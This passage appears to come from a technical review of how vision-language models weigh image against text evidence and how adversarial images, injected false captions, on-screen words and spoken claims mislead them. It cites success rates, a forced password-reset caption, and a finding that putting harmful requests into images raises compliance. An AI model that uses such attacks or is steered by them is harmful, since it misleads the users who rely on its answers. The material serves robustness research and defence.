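The attack formula adds the same two quantities that the conflict formula compares. P and Q would both have a text preference ratio of 100% on items like this one, even though one can withstand 2.4 times as much opposing evidence as the other. Average log-odds would show that difference but would not be enough to rank models by robustness, because strong image evidence makes a model both less likely to follow text in a conflict and harder to mislead in an attack.

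Two changes to Q illustrate the problem. The first raises the clear photograph's image evidence from 3 to 6, perhaps because the model is better at reading pictures. The second keeps the evidence at 3 and doubles the image weight to 2.

| | Q | Q with stronger image evidence | Q with a higher image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in an ordinary conflict | +0.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Follows | Text | Image | Image |
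| Perturbation that flips the answer | 13.2/255 | 19.2/255 | 9.6/255 |

Both altered versions now follow the image, with identical log-odds, but one is harder to attack than the original and the other is easier. A conflict test with both inputs present can't tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires measuring the evidence from each input alone, as Barua and colleagues did.

Sensitivity matters at least as much as image weight. Halving Q's sensitivity doubles the perturbation it can withstand, from 13.2/255 to 26.4/255. Halving its image weight raises the limit only to 20.4/255, because a lower weight also reduces the photograph's initial support for the truth.

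Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, come closest to measuring sensitivity to each input separately. They asked four models to draw boxes around named objects and searched for the smallest changes that made the boxes wrong. The search altered the image, the prompt, or both, drawing on 12 kinds of image damage, such as fog, blur and compression, and 8 kinds of prompt damage, such as misspellings and distracting text. Qwen3-VL-4B was more susceptible to prompt changes than to image changes, while Kimi-VL failed under all three conditions, often by producing malformed output. Weissl and colleagues argue that models with similar overall failure rates can have different weak points.

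Their results can't be put into the formula, though. The prompt told the model which object to find but gave no evidence about where it was. The search also used ordinary image damage, without access to the model's gradients. An attacker who computes each pixel's change can probably move the image evidence much further for the same budget.

### Attacks that only erase the image

If an attack removes the image evidence without supporting any other answer, the model's answer depends only on the text and the prior. With image evidence of 0, the log-odds are 8.7 for P and 3.6 for Q, so both models still give the true answer.

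Some attacks seem to erase evidence from the image. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) attacks the vectors that the vision encoder produces and concludes that the altered vectors have probably lost the original visual information. It tested the attack partly by asking models to describe the image, with no other source for the answer in the prompt. The same perturbation might do little harm if the prompt also included a passage stating the answer. Truthful text should therefore help more against attacks that only scramble the encoder's output than against targeted attacks, which must make the image strongly support a particular wrong answer.

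Erasing the image evidence can still change the answer if the prior disfavors the truth. Suppose the photograph shows and the passage describes a horse with five legs, and the prior log-odds of five against four are −5. Before the attack, Q's log-odds are 3.6 (text) + 3 (image) − 5 = +1.6, so it answers five. Without the image evidence they fall to −1.4, and it answers four. P still answers five, because its text contribution of 8.7 outweighs the prior.

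An attack labelled as untargeted may do more than erase the image. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* includes a classifier of image-text pairs from the Food101 dataset that relied heavily on the text. Its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 5.0% without the text, but only to 78.3% without the image. Attacking the image lowered accuracy to 72.8%. If the attack had only erased the image, accuracy should have been about 78.3%. On some items, the attacked images must have supported wrong answers strongly enough to outweigh correct text, despite the classifier's strong preference for text.

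### Training a model to trust images more

Developers who want to correct "blind faith in text" may train models to rely more on images. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports a method that raises the share of attention on image tokens and makes models more resistant to false captions. Accuracy with corrupted captions rose from 36.8% to 42.9% in one comparison and from 30.5% to 39.3% in another.

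Under the additive rule, such a gain could have several causes, with different implications for security. The model may extract stronger evidence from the image, like the version of Q that became harder to attack. Or it may give the image more weight or the text less, and either change makes an adversarial image more harmful when the text is true. Better scores on false captions don't distinguish these causes, and neither does more attention to image tokens, because attention is a poor measure of how much a model relies on an input.

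The training method in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* is designed to avoid the trade-off. It first enlarges the smaller of the two margins, so that the classifier learns more from the input it had underused, and then adjusts the weights to raise the bound. For the action classifier, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 32.7% under an attack on the sound, from 64.3% to 75.8% on unaltered inputs, and from 23.0% to 59.1% without any sound. The equivalent for a vision-language model would be to improve how well it uses each input alone before changing the balance between them, but this is an extrapolation from small classifiers.

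### When the attack changes how the model reads the text

So far we have assumed that the attacker changes only the image evidence, which is doubtful for a vision-language model. When the image comes first in the prompt, the model processes each word of the passage with access to the image vectors. Perturbing the image can therefore change how the model represents the passage, even if the text stays the same.

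An appendix to *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* extends the bound to models that mix their inputs before the final layer. Each margin then depends on both inputs. If an attacker perturbs only the image, the extended bound becomes

smallest perturbation that flips the answer ≥ lead / (image weight × effect on the image margin + text weight × effect on the text margin)

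Each effect is the most that an image perturbation of size one can change the margin. If each 1/255 of perturbation also reduces the text's contribution by 1 unit in both P and Q, P flips at 11.7 / 3 = 3.9/255 and Q at 6.6 / 1.5 = 4.4/255. The large difference between the two models nearly disappears, and the models' separate responses to the image and the text would not have predicted either number. P still flips first, but a strong enough effect on the text's contribution in Q alone would reverse the order.

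Two studies suggest that such effects occur. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) computes one perturbation for many images using only the vision encoder, without the language model or any text. In five models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the perturbed images also disturbed the language model's attention to the text tokens.

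Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, studied attacks computed through the whole model. As the attack on InternVL-2.5 progressed, image tokens gained influence on the answer and text tokens lost it in some middle-layer attention heads. The altered image still worked with a new question when this pattern persisted, and failed when it broke down. If the attack makes the model give text less weight, a text weight measured on ordinary conflicts will overstate the protection that truthful text gives. But attention to the image could also rise because the image now carries stronger evidence, even if the weights on image and text stay the same, so the finding is a reason to doubt that these weights are fixed but doesn't show that they changed.

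The questions in that study also didn't state the correct answer, so an image that works with many different questions may still fail against text that directly contradicts it.

### When the model discounts a suspicious image

A model could also resist an attack if it detected that the image and the text disagree and gave the image less weight. Earlier research tried to train this behaviour into models that combine several sensors. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked one input at a time in models with three inputs. They found that one attacked input could outweigh two correct ones, and that a three-input model did not necessarily do better than a single-input model under the same attack.

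Their defence adds a small network that compares the inputs and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. A second component then combines the inputs, leaving out the suspect one. On one task, recognising actions in kitchen videos, the defence improved accuracy under attack by 7.8 to 25.2 percentage points, with no loss on unaltered inputs.

The defence relies on two clean inputs that agree with each other and disagree with the attacked one. With only one image and one passage, a model can detect that they disagree, but it can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the image is adversarial or the passage is false. To discount the image, it would need another clue, such as image vectors unlike those of ordinary photographs.

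### Image evidence that no one has measured

P's answer doesn't change until the opposing evidence reaches 8.7, which is almost three times the strength of a clear photograph and well outside the range in which Barua and colleagues fitted the weights. A formula that fits well within the measured range can fail outside it. For example, a model might stop responding to more image evidence beyond some point, and then no budget would be enough to change P's answer.

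The sensitivity is uncertain because it varies between images. In the attacks by Arokiaraj and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, between 50% and 67% of the photographs of trucks and trains were susceptible, but none of the photographs of birds and beds were. Simple image statistics barely predicted which photographs were susceptible. The best-known predictor for older image classifiers, which measures the texture of the objects, had a correlation of only −0.05 with how well the attack worked on the encoder. Using a single sensitivity for each model, as in the example of P and Q, would hide this variation.

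The language model may also affect how much of the encoder's damage reaches the answer. On the photographs that resisted the attack, the encoder's output had moved towards the target word "coconut". But by the last layer of the language model, "coconut" ranked 1,580 places lower than for the unaltered photographs. The reversal began around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model suppresses the corrupted signal in these cases and amplifies it in the susceptible ones. They did not alter the hidden states to test whether layers 15 to 18 cause the resistance. The amplification is also doubtful, since the average shift towards "coconut" on susceptible photographs shrank from 5,724 places at the connector to 3,754 at the last layer.

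Their other argument for the language model's role is even weaker. Given the word "A" at the start of the caption, "coconut" ranked 3,488th among the possible next words for all 200 photographs, attacked or not. The rank may have stayed the same simply because the image didn't enter that calculation, but they take it as a limit built into the model, which no perturbation of the image within the budget could shift.

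The prediction also assumes that the model chooses between two answers. *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents images meant to protect people's privacy by making a model refuse harmful questions about a picture while still answering legitimate ones. A refusal supports neither the text's answer nor a false one, so log-odds between those two answers would miss the effect.

Experimenters could test the fixed-weight assumption by measuring a model's prior, its evidence from the text, and its evidence from an attacked image shown alone, then using weights fitted to ordinary conflicts to predict its answer when both inputs are present. If the prediction held for attacks computed on the encoder alone but failed for attacks computed with the truthful passage in the prompt, the second kind of attack would probably be changing how the model combines the inputs. An image from that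 kind of attack might seem almost harmless when shown alone and still make the model answer against the passage.

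## What attacks on images show when truthful text is present

There appears to be no published experiment that measures a model's preference for image or text on ordinary conflict items and then attacks the same model's images while a truthful passage is in the prompt. In the closest one, from 2023, Cui and colleagues gave three models a correct description along with an attacked photograph, but didn't test how those models handle ordinary conflicts. Other experiments leave out the truthful text, or use visible damage instead of a computed perturbation.

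### Examples about other images

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo-9B with and without example images. Without them, the attacked image was the only image, and the rest of the context was text describing hypothetical images. With them, the model first saw four other images, each with a correct caption or answer. Schlarmann and Hein computed each perturbation through the whole model and used 1,000 examples per task.

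They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many distinctive phrases a caption shares with human-written captions. Correct captions shuffled among the wrong photographs score about 3. The scores for the question tasks, OK-VQA and VizWiz, are accuracies in percent. In the table, the attacker changes only the final image.

| Task | Example images | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
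| COCO captions | None | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| COCO captions | Four | 94.6 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Flickr30k captions | None | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | Four | 64.6 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| OK-VQA | None | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| OK-VQA | Four | 32.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| VizWiz | None | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| VizWiz | Four | 23.6 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The example images hardly helped. Their captions and answers are true but are about other photographs, so they give the model no evidence about the attacked one.

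Extra inputs can also give an attacker more to alter. Schlarmann and Hein tried to force the password-reset caption at 1/255. They succeeded on 51.7% of photographs when the model was given no example images, 53.2% when it was given four unaltered ones, and 86.0% when they could alter the example images as well.

### Questions that give something away

Cui and colleagues attacked only the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5-13B, BLIP2 (with the Flan-T5 XXL language model) and InstructBLIP-13B. The attack pushed the encoder's output away from a text describing the image, usually its main object. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack with a budget of 8/255. The attack used projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes many small steps and trims the perturbation back to the budget after each. In the caption task, the researchers checked whether the model's caption could be matched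 to the right photograph.

| Model | Captions | VQA V2 questions | ScienceQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.6% → 13.1% | 78.4% → 64.4% | 71.6% → 68.8% |
| BLIP2 | 32.3% → 1.4% | 66.9% → 50.6% | 74.7% → 69.7% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 37.8% → 1.9% | 76.1% → 56.3% | 45.1% → 40.7% |

The attacks degraded captions most and answers to science questions least. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because many questions ask about something other than the attacked object, and because the text of the question can help the model.

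LLaVA's results on VQA V2 fit the first reason. Its accuracy fell most on questions that begin with "what", such as those about an animal or a colour, and least on questions that begin with words like "is" or "can". But many of the "is" and "can" questions need only a yes or no, and a model that guesses gets about half of those right, so the answer format may explain part of the difference.

The second reason is that the question itself can provide evidence, although it isn't an independent source. "Why is the cow laying down?" implies that there is a cow, and "resting" is a good guess without any picture. Cui and colleagues note that the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it. Without the models' scores on the same questions with no image, we can't tell whether the small drop on ScienceQA means they resisted the attack or never needed the image.

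Questions did not protect OpenFlamingo in the same way. Schlarmann and Hein's attack cut its accuracy on OK-VQA from 34.7% to 1.9% with an eighth of the perturbation budget that Cui and colleagues used. The two studies tested different models, but they also used different attacks. Schlarmann and Hein altered the image to make the correct answer to a known question less probable, whereas Cui and colleagues targeted the image's main content regardless of the question. A question probably protects a model much less when the attacker knows it in advance.

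In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how well targeted adversarial images work across different prompts. They attacked a smaller BLIP2 model with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Images computed for a single prompt produced the attacker's word on 51.7% of classification prompts, 38.9% of captioning prompts and 20.5% of questions. The strongest attack raised these rates to 93.0%, 85.6% and 71.9%, so it still succeeded least often on questions, but by a smaller margin.

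The advantage of questions also depends on the target word. "Dog", for example, isn't a plausible answer to a question about the weather. When the target was "yes", the single-prompt images succeeded on 39.0% of questions but only 8.6% of classification prompts. The question therefore seems to restrict which answers are plausible rather than provide evidence about the image.

### A correct description next to the attacked image

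In another experiment, Cui and colleagues added truthful text. They had LLaVA write a general one-sentence description of each object class in the COCO photographs, then asked each model to name the main object in a photograph, with or without the description of the correct class in the prompt. These are the accuracies under the same encoder attack as before, at 8/255 and at the plainly visible 51/255.

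| Model | Description | Clean | 8/255 | 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | No | 87.5% | 48.3% | 22.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Yes | 93.7% | 73.6% | 57.1% |
| BLIP2 | No | 86.5% | 28.6% | 3.0% |
| BLIP2 | Yes | 97.7% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | No | 89.9% | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Yes | 88.9% | 66.9% | 71.6% |

At 8/255, the description raised accuracy by 25 to 59 percentage points. It also changed which model was most accurate, from LLaVA to BLIP2 at both budgets. With the description, LLaVA was the least accurate at 51/255. A robustness ranking from tests without text would therefore have been misleading for a system that also supplies accurate text. The additive rule would predict this change if the models differ in how strongly they respond to the description, but Cui and colleagues didn't measure the evidence or the weights.

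When given the description, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP did better under the larger attack budget than under the smaller one. Cui and colleagues suggest that the stronger attack made the image so uninformative that these models ignored it and relied on the text. The milder attack may have left image evidence for some wrong object, which could still compete with the description. LLaVA didn't recover, although its encoder's accuracy also fell below 10%. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because LLaVA keeps image and text tokens separate, while the other two models blend them in an extra module.

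An attacker with a larger budget can still choose a smaller perturbation, so worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The observed rise in accuracy shows that the attack wasn't aimed at the answer the model gives when it also has the text. These accuracies therefore don't measure how well truthful text would protect a model against an attacker who took the description into account when computing the perturbation.

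The experiment is also limited because a sentence about the correct class may practically state the answer, which makes it very strong text evidence. Someone also has to know the answer to choose the sentence. To avoid needing the answer, Cui and colleagues took 20 possible classes for each image, asked LLaVA about each one separately with that class's description in the prompt, and chose the class with the most confident answer. At 8/255, this method gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for the plain question and 73.6% with the correct description alone.

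This gain can't come from text that favours the correct class, because every candidate class had a description. Choosing among 20 classes is also easier than naming an object unaided. On clean ImageNet photographs, the change in format raised LLaVA's accuracy from 28.1% to 90.6%.

Truthful text may also help because it changes the prompt, since any such change might weaken a perturbation computed for the original wording. *PDA* rewords a question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers, and reports consistent gains under attack without adding any evidence about the image. This explanation matters less for Cui and colleagues' result, because their attack used no prompt. For attacks computed through the whole model, a fair test of truthful text would also need an irrelevant passage of similar length, to separate the effect of the truth from that of longer or different wording.

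### Encoder attacks without any other text

More recent attacks on the encoder work well, but the published tests mostly leave out competing text. Zini and colleagues attacked four small open models and asked each for a one-sentence description of the altered image. A separate language model judged whether the description still matched the original image (for untargeted attacks) or the attacker's chosen image (for targeted ones). They paired 1,000 source images at random with 1,000 targets.

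| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description changes, so success doesn't show whether the attack erased the image evidence or created strong evidence for something else.

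The targeted rates may be too low, because Zini and colleagues ran the attack for only 50 steps. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack at 1/255 succeeded on none of 100 photographs after 10 steps, 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Their attack went through the whole model, so the numbers don't carry over directly. Still, Phi-3.5-Vision's low rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack stopped too early. The rate didn't rise when the perturbation budget quadrupled, so the budget probably wasn't what limited the attack.

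Replacing the encoder can change robustness considerably. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports training models end to end with encoders that had learned from adversarial images and text on a large scale. Under strong attacks, these models scored on average 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning and were 11.7% more accurate on questions than models that use a robust encoder as a plug-in replacement. This suggests that much of the vulnerability depends on how the encoder responds to small changes, though training the whole model may also have changed how much it relies on images.

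### Whether attacked models fall back on their expectations

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, build a training method on the idea that an attacked image makes a model rely on its prior. They alter an image to make the correct response less probable, have the model answer the same question with the altered image, and train the model to prefer the original response over the new one. They used Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

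Their measure of image use could test whether this fallback happens:

image information gain = log P(response | question, image) − log P(response | question, blank image)

A response that is 20 times as probable with the image as without it has a gain of about 3. Gain resembles image evidence, but it measures one response instead of comparing two. Liu and colleagues use it to select 10,000 training examples whose good responses depend heavily on the image. If an attack only returned the model to its prior, the response to an attacked image should be about as probable with a blank image, so its gain from the attacked image should be close to zero. A large gain would mean the attacked image supported the wrong response.

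The available results are mixed on whether attacks make a model ignore the image or give it evidence for wrong content. BLIP2's high accuracy with a description under the strongest attack fits the idea that the model stops using the image and relies on what remains. But the captions from Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attacks at 1/255 are often oddly specific. OpenFlamingo described horses grazing in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a banana drink as a pug in an onion. These don't look like captions based on the model's general expectations, so the attack may have introduced evidence for particular wrong content. Only a comparison with the captions for a blank image could settle this.

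If an attacked model does fall back on its expectations, the attack would look harmless on questions where the truth matches them. Tests with truthful text should therefore include images that contradict common expectations.

### Damaging the image, the prompt or both

Weissl and colleagues compared the effects of ordinary damage, such as blur and misspellings, to the image, the prompt and both together on the same models. They counted only images on which the model drew boxes accurately enough before any damage. The table shows how often the search made the model fail on photographs with a single object. A failure means boxes in the wrong place, no boxes or output in an unusable format.

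| Model | Image only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 20.8% | 100% | 84.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.1% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 84.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Qwen3-VL-4B and Nemotron were much more vulnerable to changes in the prompt than to changes in the image. For InternVL3.5 and Kimi-VL, Weissl and colleagues found no significant difference between changing the image, the prompt, or both. Changing only the image was never significantly the most effective attack on any model. Changing both usually worked about as well as changing only the prompt, with smaller edits to the text.

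The comparison between models is less reliable than it appears in the table. Qwen3-VL-4B located the object correctly in 95 of the 100 undamaged photographs, but InternVL3.5 did so in only 32, so its rates come from a small and probably easier set of photographs. Most of Kimi-VL's failures were unusable output, and excluding them lowers its rates to between 8% and 15%.

InternVL3.5-8B was far more vulnerable to image damage than Qwen3-VL, even though both build on language models from the Qwen3 family. Sharing a language model family therefore doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, although the models also differ in their encoders, training and other details.

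These rates don't measure which source a model prefers when the two conflict, because a damaged prompt doesn't provide a false answer. Qwen3-VL-4B tolerated ordinary image damage, but it might not withstand an adversarial perturbation. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an earlier model from the same developers, changed its description in 93.7% of Zini and colleagues' untargeted attacks, though on a different task.

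### The same false claim in a prompt, in speech and on screen

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) asked models questions about videos with sound and inserted the same false answer into the text prompt, as speech over the soundtrack, or as words on the screen. The videos still showed the true subject.

The table shows how often four models gave the false answer. The MMA-Bench questions here are about what the video shows. The WorldSense questions are multiple-choice and combine sound and vision.

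| Model | Benchmark | Prompt | Speech | Words on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMA-Bench | 58.7% | 24.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | MMA-Bench | 1.9% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | MMA-Bench | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MMA-Bench | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | WorldSense | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | WorldSense | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
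| Gemini 3.7 Flash | WorldSense | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | WorldSense | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

The prompt was the most effective route on both benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while words on the screen were the most effective on both for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, words on the screen were the most effective on MMA-Bench and the prompt was the most effective on WorldSense. The WorldSense rates include some items on which the model would have picked the false option anyway. Models picked the false option on 10% to 18% of the unaltered items, depending on the model.

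The results don't fit a simple trade-off between trust in text and trust in images. Such a trade-off would make models that resisted the claim in the prompt easier to mislead through on-screen words, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the easiest to mislead through every input. On WorldSense, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the expected pattern. Flash-Lite resisted the claim in the prompt better than Pro did, but the on-screen words worse.

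The strength of the true evidence may explain these results better than a preference for one modality. On the MMA-Bench questions, the three Gemini models answered about 97% of the unaltered items correctly and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only 77%. On WorldSense, where all four scored between 49% and 69%, false claims worked much better. A model that is unsure of the truth has less evidence against a false claim, whichever input it comes from. However, the wording also differed, since the claim in the WorldSense speech tests began with "The answer is", while the claim on MMA-Bench only named an object.

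An attack can also have a low success rate because the model can't process the input. PandaGPT, an older model, hardly responded to false speech, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition, not robustness. When they gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same false answer in speech and on screen at once, the attack's success rate on the MMA-Bench questions rose to 83.1%, more than the sum of the 24.3% and 50.3% for the separate routes. Agreement between inputs can evidently make a claim much more persuasive, so a truthful passage might also be more persuasive when it agrees with other unaltered inputs.

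These claims are legible words, so the results apply more to typographic attacks than to small perturbations. The input modality can also affect whether a model obeys a request, as well as what it believes. Lee and colleagues found that moving harmful requests into images raised compliance by about 7 percentage points.

### Models tested for both preference and attacks

Phi-3.5-Vision is one of the few models that appear in the same version in both a conflict test and an attack study. It had a text preference ratio of 74% on Deng and colleagues' photographs, and it was the hardest model to steer towards a chosen description in Zini and colleagues' tests. That resistance can't have come from trust in a competing text, because the only text in the attack was a request to describe the image, so it isn't good evidence that text-following models are safer. Untargeted attacks still changed Phi's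 description 93% of the time.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B also appears in both kinds of study. Barua and colleagues found that it weights text evidence 1.45 times as heavily as image evidence on photographs, and targeted attacks at 0.05 succeeded on it 9.2% of the time. But this integration bias can't be ranked against Phi's text preference ratio, and neither Deng and colleagues nor Barua and colleagues tested Granite or FastVLM. The studies therefore share too few models to compare a preference ranking with Zini and colleagues' robustness ranking.

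A model's preference for image or text may not carry over from one test to another, even when the claims in both are legible. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image's option on 72% of three-way conflicts and the text's on 7%. Consistent with that preference, the false prompt almost never misled it on MMA-Bench, but it did on 46.6% of WorldSense items. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, format and the wording of the false claim, and any of these could explain the difference.

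Yang, Tang and colleagues come closest to testing both on one model. Before attacking the smaller BLIP2 model, they tried adding a plain false sentence, such as one saying the image shows a dog. The table shows how often this sentence and an adversarial image computed for a single prompt each produced the target word, averaged over the three kinds of prompt.

| Target word | False sentence | Adversarial image |
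|---|---|---|
| dog | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| fish | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| bomb | 45.6% | 32.3% |
| poison | 55.9% | 30.0% |
| sure | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| unknown | 11.3% | 13.3% |

The sentence and the adversarial image both worked well for "dog" and badly for "sure" and "unknown", so some words seem easier to elicit through either input. The more effective method differed between "fish" and "poison". So even within one model, the success of false text was only a rough guide to the success of an altered image. The researchers never paired the adversarial image with a truthful sentence, so the figures don't show which one the model would have followed.
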